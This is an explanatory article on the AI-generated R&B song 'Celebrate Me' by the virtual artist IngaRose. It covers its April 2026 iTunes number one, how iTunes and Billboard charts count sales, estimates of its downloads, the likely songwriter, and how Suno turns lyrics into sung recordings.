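# "Celebrate Me": the AI-generated song that reached number one on iTunes in April 2026

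## What is "Celebrate Me", and what happened in April 2026?

"Celebrate Me" is an R&B song that the label Myers Music released on 31 March 2026 under the artist name IngaRose. In mid-April it became the best-selling song in the US iTunes store and led a worldwide ranking of iTunes sales. IngaRose's pictures, biography and accounts on the main social platforms present a female soul singer, but no such performer exists. Software generated the voice, which makes "Celebrate Me" an AI-generated recording, meaning that AI produced at least the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. IngaRose is an AI artist, a performer with a name and pictures but no human singer behind the voice.

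The song blends R&B, soul and pop. Its lyrics are about self-reliance and giving yourself credit for getting through hard times partly by your own strength. After the song became popular, the IngaRose account thanked its listeners and offered it to them as self-affirmation. The singer and actress Bette Midler accused the AI of stealing from human artists, but she still called the track "a good song" and mentioned the chokes in the voice and the sorrowful sounds, according to Lindsay (2026), in *Bette Midler Flames Chart-Topping AI Song as 'Cultural Genocide'*.

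In April, the Instagram profile openly credited the software: "Human written lyrics, Real stories. Stems & arrangement refined using Suno". (Stems are the separate layers of a recording, such as the vocal or the drums.) It also invited singers to get in touch if they wanted to record the songs or needed a writer. Other profiles are written as if by an ordinary singer-songwriter. On the *IngaRose* page of Shazam, Apple's service for identifying songs, a set of answers "in the artist's words" describes someone who wrote poetry when young and later turned the poems into songs. The favourite albums are by Adele, Duffy and Lauryn Hill, who seemed to the writer to have "truly lived and felt" what they sang. The same three sentences about an old betrayal answer two different questions, which suggests that somebody filled in the form in a hurry. These may well be a real songwriter's memories, though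 sources disagree about who that songwriter is.

### Downloads, streams and Suno

iTunes is Apple's shop for digital music. A buyer pays about a dollar for a song, once, and keeps the file; that purchase is a download. A stream is one play of a song on a service such as Spotify or Apple Music, where the listener pays a subscription or sits through advertisements and owns nothing afterwards. Apple runs both iTunes and Apple Music, and each has its own top 100, which confuses people. The iTunes chart ranks recent sales and the Apple Music chart ranks plays. Since most listeners no longer buy single songs, a track can lead the first list and be missing from the second.

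Suno is a commercial service that makes complete songs, vocals included. In its app-store listing, the company promises "fully-produced songs and beats with a single prompt", which can be a line of text, a hummed tune or a tapped beat. Users can make ten songs a day for free. The entertainment journalist Roger Friedman tried it while writing about IngaRose. In *iTunes Gamed Again with Another AI Singer at Number 1*, Friedman (2026) reports that he typed in "smokey robinson sounds like bruce springsteen" and got back several songs that he thought could play on the radio without anyone knowing the difference. One of them, "Backseat Hallelujah", came with its own artwork.

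### From release to number one

The coverage of "Celebrate Me" gives no dated chart positions for the first two weeks of April. The usual account is that the song spread on TikTok, the short-video app, and that downloads followed. *AI Artists Are Topping the Charts in 2026* (giacomo.mov, 2026) reports that the song climbed steadily through early April and was used in more than 300,000 TikTok videos. That post appeared around 22 April on the blog of a company that sells AI music videos, but the entertainment site Primetimer had published the same figure on 18 April. None of the reports give a sales total. Adding a song to a TikTok video is free, so the figure is good evidence that people knew the song but weak evidence of how many bought it.

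The first dated report that the song was number one is Friedman's, published on 16 April on Showbiz411, the entertainment news site he founded. The word "again" in his headline refers to the recent iTunes success of Eddie Dalton, an AI blues and soul singer invented by Dallas Little, a content creator in Greenville, South Carolina. At their peak, Dalton's songs held eleven places in the iTunes top 100, and more than half a dozen were still there when IngaRose arrived.

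On Friday 17 April, Pop Base, a pop-culture news account on X, posted one sentence with a picture: "The current #1 song on U.S. & Global iTunes is AI-generated." The sentence doesn't name the song or the artist. Apple runs a separate store for each country, and outside trackers compile the "global" ranking from the national charts.

A news story from the same days went further, reporting that the song was number one in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and New Zealand, and that IngaRose had five songs in the US top 100 "as of Friday afternoon". Those lines survive in a thread on the forum network Lemmy, where a user named ccunning quoted them to question them. giacomo.mov lists the same countries and also gives five as the number of songs. None of these writers named the other four songs.

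The IngaRose accounts were large by then, though not enormous.

| Platform | Count | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 228,000 followers | 16 April | Friedman |
| Instagram | 251,000 followers | about 22 April | giacomo.mov |
| TikTok | more than 240,000 followers, 1.4 million likes | about 22 April | giacomo.mov |
| YouTube | more than 90,000 subscribers | about 22 April | giacomo.mov |
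| Spotify | more than 942,000 monthly listeners | about 22 April | giacomo.mov |

IngaRose's Instagram following grew by only about a tenth in the week of the headlines, so most of those followers were there before the press coverage.

Spotify counts anyone who has played an artist at least once in the past four weeks as a monthly listener, so the figure of 942,000 could mean about a million plays or many more. That listener count is respectable for an independent act. Breaking Rust, an AI country act, had over two million monthly listeners in November 2025, according to The Independent's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now* (2025).

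In the Lemmy thread, ccunning tried to check the claim about five songs by scrolling through Apple Music's Top 100 for the United States, and did not find IngaRose. Another user pointed out that this chart ranks streams, while the news was about sales. The search still suggests that IngaRose was absent from the 100 most-played songs on Apple Music within days of leading Apple's sales ranking. This is thin evidence, since it rests on one user's search and nobody in the thread posted a screenshot, but it agrees with press coverage at the time, which found no comparable impact on the Spotify and Apple Music streaming charts.

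### How the news travelled

Many outlets ran the story within a few days, but few seem to have looked at a chart. Friedman did the most first-hand work. He quoted the Instagram profile, counted about a dozen videos on YouTube and tried the software. He did not establish who had made the song, writing only that it was "quite possibly" Dallas Little again. Pop Base attached a picture to its post and gave no other source.

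Later coverage mostly repeated earlier coverage. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) credits Pop Base and embeds its post, with no sign of a separate check. It also overstates the claim, saying that the song was selling more than any other record in the world. An iTunes ranking cannot show that, because it excludes other download stores and all CD and vinyl sales. The article also appears to get an earlier AI hit wrong. It says Breaking Rust topped Billboard's country download chart with "Living on Borrowed Time", but The Independent reported at the time that the song was "Walk My Walk".

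Gadget Review's *Another Fake AI Performer Just Reached No. 1 on iTunes* rightly qualified the chart position with "reportedly", but it strengthened Friedman's guess about Little from "quite possibly" to "likely connected" without showing any new evidence. The entertainment sites Dexerto and Primetimer covered the song the same week, as did USA Today's site For The Win, in a piece that Yahoo republished. An online encyclopedia soon had an entry on IngaRose, which cites most of these articles, the Instagram account and a Threads post. The entry presents Friedman's guess as the finding of several journalistic investigations.

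The song had reached number one by 16 April, when Friedman saw it at the top, but nobody recorded the exact day. giacomo.mov wrote that IngaRose had hit number one "five days ago", which works out at 17 April, the day of the Pop Base post. That was probably the day the news broke widely.

The US number one is the best-supported claim, because Friedman and Pop Base reported it a day apart and neither cites the other. The worldwide number one comes from Pop Base, and later articles repeat it. The claims about Britain, France, Canada and New Zealand, and about the five songs in the top 100, rest only on press reports, which agree with one another but may share a single origin. giacomo.mov still described the count of five as "current" almost a week later, but it matches the count in the Friday news story and was probably out of date by then.

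### From late April to December 2026

Dated reports put the song at number one on two consecutive days, 16 and 17 April. Whether it stayed there longer is uncertain, because the store displays only its current ranking and the length of the run can be established only from what people reported at the time. The only evidence of when it fell is in the same Lemmy thread, where ccunning opened the right chart after the correction and noted that the song was "not #1 anymore". The comment has no exact date, but it refers back to "Friday" and to a "one day change", so the song had probably lost the top spot within days of 17 April, perhaps by that weekend. One user in the thread wondered whether Apple had taken the songs off the chart by hand, but offered no evidence.

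"Celebrate Me" has no known placing on any Billboard chart or any country's official national chart. All five of its reported number ones were in Apple's iTunes store. Leading iTunes in Britain, for example, doesn't make a song number one on the UK's official singles chart, which also counts streams. The lack of a reported Billboard position is a little surprising, because earlier AI artists' Billboard positions received a lot of press coverage. "Walk My Walk" spent at least two weeks at the top of Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. Xania Monet, whose songs are made with Suno from lyrics by the poet and designer Telisha "Nikki" Jones, reached number 21 on Hot Gospel Songs, according to Pulse Nigeria, and giacomo.mov credits the same project with the first AI song on a Billboard radio chart. If "Celebrate Me" had reached a Billboard chart, someone writing about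 it in April would probably have mentioned it. Still, Billboard publishes many charts, including small genre ones, and a low placing on one of those could easily have gone unreported.

IngaRose's follow-up single, "Feeling Good Today", had a release date in early April, before "Celebrate Me" reached number one, and "Her Truth" came later. The Shazam profile singles out another song, "You Never Choose Me", as special; it is about the betrayal in those duplicated answers. There are no known reports of any of these three songs reaching number one.

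The song then dropped out of the news for about four months, until Midler attacked it on Instagram on Friday 21 August. She described "Celebrate Me" as "currently on the charts", and Lindsay, reporting the next day for the entertainment news site TheWrap, called it a viral hit. If Midler was right, the song had either stayed on a chart or returned to one. But "the charts" could mean any of dozens of lists, and no August position for the song has come to light, so her remark is weak evidence of a second run. It does show that the song was still finding new listeners nearly five months after its release.

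Friedman (2026) reported in *Number 1 on iTunes* that another AI artist had the number one song on iTunes on 2 November. The song, "Tell Me, How is Heaven?", is a Christian rock song about grief and was also made with Suno. Friedman called the iTunes chart "easily manipulated".

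## What does a number one on iTunes measure?

A number one song on iTunes has outsold every other song in one country's iTunes store over a short recent period. The position doesn't show how many copies the song sold, and the number needed is now small. On an ordinary day in the United States, about a thousand downloads are probably enough. A worldwide number one is harder to interpret, because the list the April reports probably used adds up chart positions rather than sales.

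### What Apple counts, and what it keeps to itself

Only purchases count towards the chart. Apple's *Understand your analytics*, a guide for musicians, defines a purchase as a customer buying a song or album from the iTunes Store.

Positions on the chart can change within hours. *Apple Music and iTunes Chart positions are different*, a help page by Dom for the music-data company Chartmetric, says the charts update several times a day. It gives the example of a song that was number 22 on the pop chart at 11 am and number 36 at 2 pm. In *itunes charts, are they for country only*, a thread on Apple's customer forum, one user watched a band move 14 places in an hour. Such swings would be very unlikely if the chart added up a whole week of sales. Chart followers often describe it as a ranking of the past day's sales, which fits these swings, but no one has shown that Apple ever published the period.

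Apple is also not known to have said whether the latest hours count for more, or how it counts several copies bought by one customer. A user in the same forum thread wrote that Apple had refused to explain the method, to stop content owners "gaming the system". This is a customer's account, not Apple's, but the motive is plausible because a label that knew the exact period would know when to concentrate its purchases.

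Some rules do become public. Daily Rind, a blog that advises record labels on releases, reported that from the end of December 2015 Apple counted pre-orders towards the iTunes album chart on the day of release instead of as they came in. Weeks of orders could then count towards a single day's ranking. The change concerned albums, so it doesn't directly apply to "Celebrate Me", but it shows how much a chart position can depend on when Apple counts a sale.

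Apple also releases a feed that gives each song's sales as a fraction of the number one's. Kworb, a chart-tracking site that one man runs as a hobby, reads this feed. In an example from its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a value of 0.6782 means that a song is selling 67.82% of what the number one is selling. The feed doesn't include sales totals, so a song at 0.5 could be 500 copies behind the leader or 50,000. According to Kworb, the values also fluctuate and occasionally revert to older ones, which is a good reason to be careful with a position that somebody saw only once.

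### The "global iTunes chart"

The "global" ranking in the April reports is probably Kworb's. Kworb converts a song's position in each country into points and adds them up, counting only the highest-placed version if several are on sale.

Kworb does not weight countries by how much they buy. According to its FAQ, using real market shares would make the United States and the United Kingdom dwarf everywhere else, which the site's owner finds uninteresting. The points have "absolutely nothing to do with sales", and Kworb refers people who want sales figures to other sources. Some national stores sell so little that they don't have a top 200, so a handful of purchases may earn a high position in the smaller ones.

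Kworb's *Worldwide iTunes Song Chart* (2026) for 1 July shows how this affects the ranking. It covers 60 countries. A dash below means the song had no position in that country.

| Song | Worldwide | Points | US | UK | France | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakira and Burna Boy, "Dai Dai" | 1 | 17,048 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Snow Patrol and Kylie Minogue, "These Alarms" | 11 | 7,912 | – | 1 | 18 | – | 2 |
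| Ella Langley, "Choosin' Texas" | 12 | 7,264 | 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |

A song can top the worldwide list by being fairly popular in many countries. "Dai Dai" was first worldwide but tenth in the US. It was number one in only four countries (Belgium, France, Luxembourg and Switzerland), but it earned points in more than thirty. "Choosin' Texas" was number one in the US, Canada and Australia but got less than half as many points, and it finished behind "These Alarms", which didn't chart in the US. Given the size of the American and British markets, "Choosin' Texas" very probably sold more copies that day than "Dai Dai" did.

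Pop Base probably meant this list, but nobody has confirmed it. Neither Pop Base nor Pulse Nigeria named a chart. Kworb archives its daily lists, and the entry for 17 April would settle the question.

The July figures allow a rough check. Press reports put "Celebrate Me" at number one in five countries. On 1 July, "Choosin' Texas" was first in three countries and third in the UK and New Zealand, but it was far from the top of the worldwide list. Two more first places would have raised it a lot, but unless mid-April was unusually quiet, "Celebrate Me" would also have needed decent positions in many other countries. So if the claim comes from Kworb, the song had buyers in many countries besides the five in the headlines, though possibly very few in each.

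### How many sales a US number one takes

The best guide to iTunes sales is Digital Song Sales, the music magazine Billboard's weekly chart of paid downloads in the United States, which also covers other download stores. Wikipedia's *List of Billboard Digital Song Sales number ones of 2025* gives sales figures for 39 of the year's 52 weekly number ones, with a median of 8,000 copies. In 21 of those 39 weeks, the number one sold between 6,000 and 8,000 copies.

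The year's highest sales figure was 33,000, for Kendrick Lamar's "Not Like Us" in February, around the time of his Super Bowl half-time show. The lowest was 4,000, for "Golden" by Huntrix in December. "Golden" was popular, but few of its listeners were buying it. It had more audio streams worldwide than any other song in the first half of 2026, about 1.1 billion, according to the *Midyear Report* (2026) from Luminate, which supplies Billboard's sales and streaming data.

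A weekly total of 6,000 to 8,000 copies is roughly 860 to 1,140 a day, but this is only an approximate guide to the iTunes chart. The weekly totals include sales in other stores, so the iTunes share is smaller. However, different songs can lead on different days, and each day's leader has to outsell the week's eventual winner that day, so the number needed can be higher than the winner's daily average. About a thousand copies seems a fair estimate for an ordinary day at number one.

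Bruce Springsteen's "Streets of Minneapolis" had extraordinary daily sales in January 2026. Springsteen, one of the most famous songwriters in America, released it on Wednesday 28 January to protest the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis, the biggest news story in the country. The song sold 16,000 downloads in two days, before Billboard's sales week ended on Thursday. That was enough to enter Digital Song Sales at number one, a position Springsteen had never reached since the chart began in 2004. In one day, the song sold about as many copies as a typical leader sells in a week.

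These numbers would have looked tiny ten years earlier. Americans bought about 1.3 billion single-song downloads in 2012, around the peak of the format, and in October 2015 Adele's "Hello" sold 1.1 million in its first week. According to Luminate, the songs on the ten biggest albums in the US, including those by Morgan Wallen, Bad Bunny, BTS and Taylor Swift, sold about 1.26 million downloads combined in the first half of 2026, slightly more than "Hello" sold in that one week.

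A download is also cheap. Since 2009, most songs in the US store have cost 69 cents, 99 cents or $1.29. A lower price can help a song climb the chart, because a cheap sale appears to count as much as a full-price one. Headline Planet's *Ava Max's "My Head & My Heart" Earns #1 On US iTunes*, an older report, lists being in the store's "69-Cent Pop Hits" selection as one reason that song rose. None of the April coverage gives the price of "Celebrate Me". At the usual prices, a thousand downloads would cost between $690 and $1,290.

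### How many copies did "Celebrate Me" sell?

The press gave no sales total for the song, and no public figure is known from Luminate, Billboard or the song's label. Any number has to be estimated, and the timing makes that harder.

A chart week runs from Friday to Thursday, according to *Charts*, a page of Luminate's user guide. Dated reports put "Celebrate Me" at the top of iTunes on two days, Thursday 16 April and Friday 17 April, which fell in different chart weeks. Even if the song sold very well for several days around then, Billboard would have split those sales between two weekly charts, and the song might have led neither.

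Competition from Olivia Rodrigo's single "drop dead" is probably why "Celebrate Me" lost the top spot so soon, and it is a more ordinary explanation than Apple removing the song by hand. According to Weverse Magazine, "drop dead" went to number one on Digital Song Sales and on the Hot 100, Billboard's main US song chart, in the first week of May. Billboard dates its charts more than a week after the sales they count, so a chart from the start of May covers the week that began on 17 April. Kworb's list of 1 July gives "drop dead" 75 days on the chart, which also puts its first appearance at about 17 or 18 April. Rodrigo's song therefore seems to have arrived on the day that Pop Base announced the AI number one.

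For the seven days around the peak, a reasonable range is 3,000 to 14,000 downloads in the United States:

- The low figure assumes that the song led only on the two reported days, at 1,000 copies a day, and sold 200 a day on the other five.
- The high figure assumes that it led for all seven days and sold 2,000 a day, about twice the ordinary rate.

The true number is more likely to be in the lower half of the range. For the high figure to be right, the song would have to have spent a week at number one, which nobody reported. The sales would probably also have to have been split between two chart weeks, because 14,000 in one chart week would have beaten most of the weekly leaders of 2025, and somebody would probably have noticed. At normal prices, the range is equivalent to about $2,000 to $18,000 in purchases, before Apple takes its share. This excludes sales in other countries and sales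 of IngaRose's other songs.

Kworb also estimates weekly US sales, which may provide better evidence. It combines Apple's ratios with the totals that Billboard later reports, and says its final estimates are usually off by no more than 10%. But no April report includes a Kworb estimate for "Celebrate Me".

### Why combined charts give a different answer

The Hot 100 converts downloads, physical singles, streams and radio play into equivalent song sales at set rates, then adds them up. Billboard changed the rates to give streams more weight from the charts dated 17 January 2026, as mxdwn's *Billboard Charts Will Weight On-Demand Streaming More Favorably in 2026* (2025) reported. Luminate's *Equivalent weighting* lists the old and new rates.

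| What equals one download on the Hot 100 | Until the end of 2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Streams by paying subscribers | 125 | 100 |
| Streams with advertising | 375 | 250 |
| Programmed streams (the service picks the song, as radio does) | 500 | 400 |
| Radio audience | 800 | 700 |

Buying a song once for a dollar does as much for its Hot 100 position as 100 plays by a paying subscriber, but the biggest hits get millions of plays a week. "Choosin' Texas", the most-streamed song in the US in the first half of 2026, had 570.9 million US audio streams in that period, according to Luminate, or about 22 million a week. At the new rates, those streams count as between 88,000 and 220,000 sales a week, depending on how many of the listeners were paying subscribers. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because Luminate's total includes YouTube, which Billboard left out of its 2026 charts.)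 A typical download leader's 7,000 sales would add only a few per cent to that.

In two days, Springsteen's "Streets of Minneapolis" had 16,000 downloads, 678,000 US streams and a radio audience of 175,000. The streams convert to between 2,700 and 6,800 sales and the radio play to 250, so downloads made up at least two thirds of the song's total. It reached number one on the download chart but number 20 on Hot Rock & Alternative Songs, which combines downloads, streams and radio play for those genres alone. "Celebrate Me" probably sold fewer copies in a week than Springsteen's song did in those two days, so it's not surprising that it has no known place on the Hot 100. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026), published on 4 August, describes a different song as the first AI-generated hit on that chart. If that is right, "Celebrate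 Me" had not reached the Hot 100 by then.

The 300,000 TikTok videos would not have directly helped the song on Billboard's charts. TikTok reports no plays to Luminate, according to Luminate's *Methodology FAQs*, so a song that people hear mainly on TikTok gains nothing on those charts until they stream or buy it elsewhere.

People who buy downloads also favor different genres from people who stream. According to Luminate, R&B and hip-hop account for about 25% of audio streams in the US but only 13% of song downloads, while rock accounts for 19% of streams and 23% of downloads. Country and Christian music also have a larger share of downloads than of streams. It is therefore slightly odd that an R&B song led the download chart but was streamed so little.

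"Celebrate Me" was reportedly number one on iTunes in New Zealand in mid-April. The country's official singles chart, which counts streams as well as sales, had Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" at number one for 17–23 April, the song's 35th week on the chart. Aotearoa Music Charts' *Official Top 40 Singles* (2026) shows the top three songs in the same order as the week before. Millions of repeated plays keep a combined chart steady, while an iTunes chart can change faster because it doesn't count streams.

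The gap is just as wide worldwide. Billboard's Global 200 combines streams and downloads from more than 200 countries. It counts 200 paid streams or 900 ad-supported streams as one sale, according to Luminate's *Billboard Equivalents*. Weverse Magazine reported that Rodrigo's "drop dead" entered the chart at number one with 67.7 million streams in a week. A song with no streams would have needed between 75,000 and 340,000 downloads to match that. IngaRose is not among the five acts that Wikipedia's *List of Billboard Global 200 number ones of 2026* names as reaching the top for the first time that year.

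IngaRose had nearly a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the same week, by giacomo.mov's count. If every listener played IngaRose's songs ten times that month, a generous assumption for an act that many people had only just discovered, all the songs together would have had at most 2.5 million plays a week. That is less than 4% of the figure for Rodrigo's single. Rodrigo's total covers every streaming service and IngaRose's covers only Spotify, but counting the other services would still leave IngaRose far behind.

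"Celebrate Me" is not in the top five of Luminate's ranking of songs made partly or wholly with AI, which is based on worldwide audio streams from January to mid-June. The fifth song, Breaking Rust's "Livin' on Borrowed Time", had 32.4 million streams. If Luminate recognised "Celebrate Me" as AI music, which is not certain, the song had fewer than that in its first eleven weeks, or under three million a week on average. Its late release does little to explain its absence, because "Valhalla Calling" by Ragal Ironbull came out three days later and finished fourth with 32.6 million. In the US, Luminate's most-streamed AI-generated song of the period ranked 4,304th among all songs, so on the same assumption "Celebrate Me" ranked lower than that.

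## Who made the song, and which parts came from AI?

A songwriter known publicly only as Ingrid probably wrote the lyrics of "Celebrate Me", and Suno produced the voice and probably most of the music. Another account credits the project to Dallas Little, the creator of Eddie Dalton, but it began as a guess and nobody has published evidence for it. Nobody has confirmed the Ingrid account either.

### Ingrid or Dallas Little?

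According to giacomo.mov, IngaRose's Spotify profile names the person behind the act as Ingrid. It describes her as a songwriter and the project as "her way of getting her work out into the world", though that wording could be a journalist's summary. The same post credits Music Ally, a music business news site, with the idea that the songs are samples of a writer's work that might attract singers. Music Ally covered IngaRose on 20 April, a day or two before the post appeared, so it may well be the source of the Ingrid detail too. Artists or their representatives write their own Spotify biographies, so this is a first-hand but unchecked claim.

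Friedman, who first suggested Little, didn't say why, but Little was the obvious person to suspect when a second invented soul singer appeared on the iTunes chart within weeks of Eddie Dalton.

Others then repeated the guess with more confidence. Gadget Review called it "likely," and the online encyclopedia later attributed it to journalists. By May, the encyclopedia entry also included the argument that the two acts shared production methods and had overlapping release patterns. The entry cites two articles for this, but one of them, Friedman's, doesn't compare the acts' production or their release dates, so the argument must have come from the other article or from whoever edited the entry. None of the people who made or repeated the guess reported asking Little about it.

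Even if the argument is accurate, it is weak, because most people who make AI songs use the same software, Suno. In the first quarter of 2026, 90.4% of the songs submitted to the Sonic Intelligence Academy, a company that runs charts of AI music, involved Suno, according to AI Musicpreneur, a website for AI musicians. R&B and soul was the most common genre, with 31.7% of submissions. Two AI soul singers made with Suno therefore need not have much else in common.

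Some evidence also suggests that Little did not make the song. He releases AI music through his own company, Crunchy Records, while "Celebrate Me" came out on Myers Music. giacomo.mov lists other acts that Little appears to have created, including an unnamed country singer and characters called Cody Crotchburn and Cade Winslow, but treats IngaRose as someone else's project. A label name is easy to invent, so none of this rules him out.

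The better reason to believe in Ingrid is that IngaRose's profiles include offers to write for other singers. On Instagram, singers who "need a writer" can get in touch. On Shazam, the remaining ambition listed is "Starting to write for more artists, if they'll have me." These offers make more sense from a songwriter who wants commissions than from someone whose business is releasing songs by invented singers. That person would have to reply to real singers as Ingrid and then write for them. Inga is also a common short form of Ingrid.

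Still, one person may have written all three profiles, so they aren't independent evidence, and that person could have invented both Ingrid and IngaRose. The two versions could also both be partly true. Ingrid might write the words while somebody else uses Suno and runs the label and the social media accounts. Nobody has publicly identified the owner of Myers Music.

Songwriting credits would help identify the writer. Songwriters' royalty societies keep public databases of registered songs and their writers, but none of the April coverage cites an entry for "Celebrate Me". There is no known interview with Ingrid, and no known statement from Little claiming or denying the project. Based on public information, Ingrid is much more likely than Little to be the writer, though a surname and an interview would be stronger evidence than all the profiles combined.

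### What the profiles claim, and what they leave out

The Instagram biography is short but fairly carefully worded. "Human written lyrics" refers only to the words. Someone who had also composed the tune would probably have said so, since that would have been the more impressive claim. "Real stories" describes the subject of the lyrics, not how the recording was made.

The next phrase, "Stems & arrangement refined using Suno", is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means the writer had at least a rough recording before using Suno. This is possible, because a songwriter could hum a tune over a few chords, upload it to Suno and get back a full production. But someone might also write "refined" because it sounds better than "generated". No demo or earlier version of "Celebrate Me" has come to light, so there is no way to tell how much of the song existed before Suno was used.

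The biography never mentions the voice, but a vocal is one of a song's stems, so the phrase about Suno may be meant to include it. The invitation to singers who want to "bring these songs to life" also implies that no human singer has recorded them yet.

The answers on Shazam never mention software, but they fit this account because they sound more like a lyricist's than a singer's. They are all about writing or about listening to other people's albums, and none describes singing, performing or recording. When asked for an early musical memory, the person recalled writing poetry.

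The table sets out what this leaves for each part of the song.

| Part | What the project claims | What is probably true |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | A human wrote them | Likely true, but no draft, credit or interview supports it |
| Melody | Nothing specific | Unknown; probably Suno's, unless the writer uploaded a tune |
| Voice | Nothing explicit, though Suno "refined" the stems | Suno generated it; no human singer is known |
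| Arrangement | "Refined" with Suno | Mostly or wholly Suno's |
| Pictures | Nothing | Almost certainly AI-generated, since the singer doesn't exist; the tool is unknown |

The voice is the part of the song that most clearly came from AI. Because software sang words that a person reportedly wrote, critics and defenders can end up arguing about different parts of the song. Lindsay reported that Bette Midler called it "created and sung by a machine" and included "every thought" in what she said the machine had stolen. She was right about the singing, but if the Instagram biography is accurate, the words and the thoughts in them came from a person.

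The voice could also be a copy of the songwriter's own. Some musicians train software on recordings of themselves and use it to generate vocals. The British musician Imogen Heap, for example, built a vocal model from recordings made throughout her career, according to AI Musicpreneur. Nothing suggests that Ingrid did this, and a songwriter who could sing well enough to supply the voice would have less need to advertise for singers.

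### Xania Monet and Telisha Jones

Xania Monet is the closest comparison, because Telisha Jones has publicly described how she divides the work with AI. Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that Jones, who lives in Mississippi, was already writing poems and lyrics when she began experimenting with Suno. She said she wrote all of Monet's lyrics and then set them to music with the help of AI, according to Reuters' *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* (2026). Reuters was reporting from the first AI Music Awards, which the Sonic Intelligence Academy held in Los Angeles in November.

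In the Science Friday radio interview *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026), Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for Billboard, said that Jones considers herself a poet but doesn't really know how to turn a poem into a finished song. If so, Suno supplies the music as well as the voice. The phrase on IngaRose's profile about turning poems into songs could easily describe this process.

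Robinson also explained who gets paid. Jones is the one who signs the contracts, and the royalties go to her. The record company Hallwood Media signed the project in 2025 after bidding that reportedly reached $3 million, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*. (Viply gives about $3 million as the value of the contract itself, which isn't quite the same thing.)

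Robinson suggested that people in Jones's position would probably compare their characters to Gorillaz, the cartoon band that the British musician Damon Albarn helped create. The comparison fits the pictures but not the voice, because Albarn himself sings on Gorillaz records, while software generates the vocals on Monet's.

Jones's claim to have written the lyrics, like Ingrid's, has only her word to support it. But Jones has given her full name, answered questions on a red carpet and signed a record deal, so a false claim could do her a lot of harm. Whoever is behind Ingrid's claim risks very little if it is false, because nobody knows who they are.

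Jones's story makes Ingrid's account more plausible, because it shows that a poet can make popular R&B in this way. But the press had covered Jones's story widely by the end of 2025, so anybody inventing a background for an AI soul singer in the spring of 2026 could have copied it.

Other successful AI acts also have anonymous makers, so anonymity is not strong evidence of deception either. Slime Dot, a rap act from Las Vegas, won two prizes at the same awards and accepted them in a pre-recorded video. Lawrence noted that its human creator had still not been publicly named. Viply reported that the South African edition of GQ first covered Slime Dot as a real artist in May 2026, then added a note that the performer was a digital avatar with an undisclosed human creator. People can also have personal reasons for using a synthetic voice. The woman behind Ava Bently, an AI country singer, lost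 her singing voice when an operation damaged her vocal cords in 2017, and she now uses AI to set her own lyrics to music.

### How common is this division of work?

The Sonic Intelligence Academy has published figures on how people use AI in their songs. Its report covers 1,551 songs that 828 artists in 57 countries submitted to its charts between 30 January and 31 March 2026. "Celebrate Me" came out on 31 March, the last day of that period, so it is very unlikely to be among them.

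The artists classified their own songs. According to AI Musicpreneur's summary, 48.4% were "AI-assisted", 33.0% were "human + AI hybrid" and 19.2% were "fully AI-generated". The shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The report's headline finding, that 81% of these creators collaborate with AI rather than leave the whole job to it, combines the first two groups.

The 81% figure doesn't show that people made most of the music, because the categories are loose. AI Musicpreneur defines a hybrid in one place as equal parts human work and AI generation, and in another as a song in which artists clone their own voices. The "AI-assisted" group covers any song that a human directs and AI tools enhance. A lyricist who had Suno do all the singing and playing might reasonably choose that label, but under the record industry's definition, the AI lead vocal would make the song an AI-generated recording.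 The 81% could therefore include many songs like "Celebrate Me".

Figures for separate tasks are more useful. Among 717 songs submitted in March, the artists reported using AI for these purposes:

| Task | Share of songs |
|---|---|
| Vocals | 66.2% |
| Composing the music | 64.3% |
| Lyrics | 40.3% |
| Mixing and mastering | 19.8% |
| Arrangement | 15.3% |

If the artists reported accurately, these figures imply that between about 26% and 60% of the songs combined an AI voice with human lyrics, as "Celebrate Me" reportedly does. The minimum assumes that every song with AI lyrics also had AI vocals, which leaves 66.2% minus 40.3%, or about 26%, with an AI voice and human lyrics. The maximum is about 60% because only 59.7% of the songs had lyrics written without AI. IngaRose's claim about the lyrics is therefore quite ordinary, though it still distinguishes the song from the two in five that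 used AI for the words.

The artists' reports do not appear to be very accurate. About nine in ten songs across the quarter involved Suno, which normally produces the arrangement along with everything else, yet artists reported an AI arrangement for only 15.3% of the March songs. Some probably counted the arrangement as part of composing. Others may have used Suno for only one layer of a song, or thought of an arrangement as their own because they had asked for it and picked the version they liked. IngaRose's "refined" could reflect the same thinking.

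The sample is also far from random. Everyone in it chose to submit a song to a chart for AI music and to disclose how they had used the software. People who hide their use of AI or upload songs in bulk to collect streaming income had little reason to enter. The academy reviews the submissions, but a reviewer can't tell from a recording who wrote its lyrics. The academy also has an interest in the result, because it runs charts and awards for these artists and argues in the report that blanket "AI-generated" policies misclassify most of their work. The true share of AI songs with human lyrics is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest. It's unclear how much lower, because the sample covers so few AI songs. Robinson told Science Friday that, according to a Suno pitch to investors, users were generating 7 million songs a day, several thousand times as many as the academy received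 in two months.

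## How does software turn lyrics into a sung recording?

Suno keeps most details of its current models secret, but its chief executive has described the general method in interviews, and researchers have published the designs of several similar systems. These sources explain most of how lyrics and a style description become a song.

### What a Suno user does

In Suno's Custom mode, the user enters a style, lyrics and a title. Pressing Create produces two different versions, according to Suno's *Create Music with Text*. If neither is right, the user changes the description and tries again. Liang (2026), in *How Dream Relic sees sound and gets it stuck in your head*, interviewed Broc Vaughn, a visual artist with little background in music production. Vaughn pasted in lyrics that had been in a notes app for years and kept trying until a track matched the intended feeling.

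The Los Angeles songwriter sad alex, by contrast, has used Suno on stalled demos, combining the best parts of its versions into a final song, as Liang (2026) reported in *sad alex on songwriting, short-form, and creative autonomy*. Suno published both interviews to promote its product, but they show how much the human contribution can vary. IngaRose's claim to have "refined" stems with Suno, if accurate, suggests a method closer to sad alex's than to Vaughn's.

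Suno's *What's New* lists the company's features from newest to oldest. Version 5.5 of the model came out on 26 March 2026, five days before "Celebrate Me", so the features listed below it already existed when the song was released.

| Task | Suno feature | Available by 31 March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
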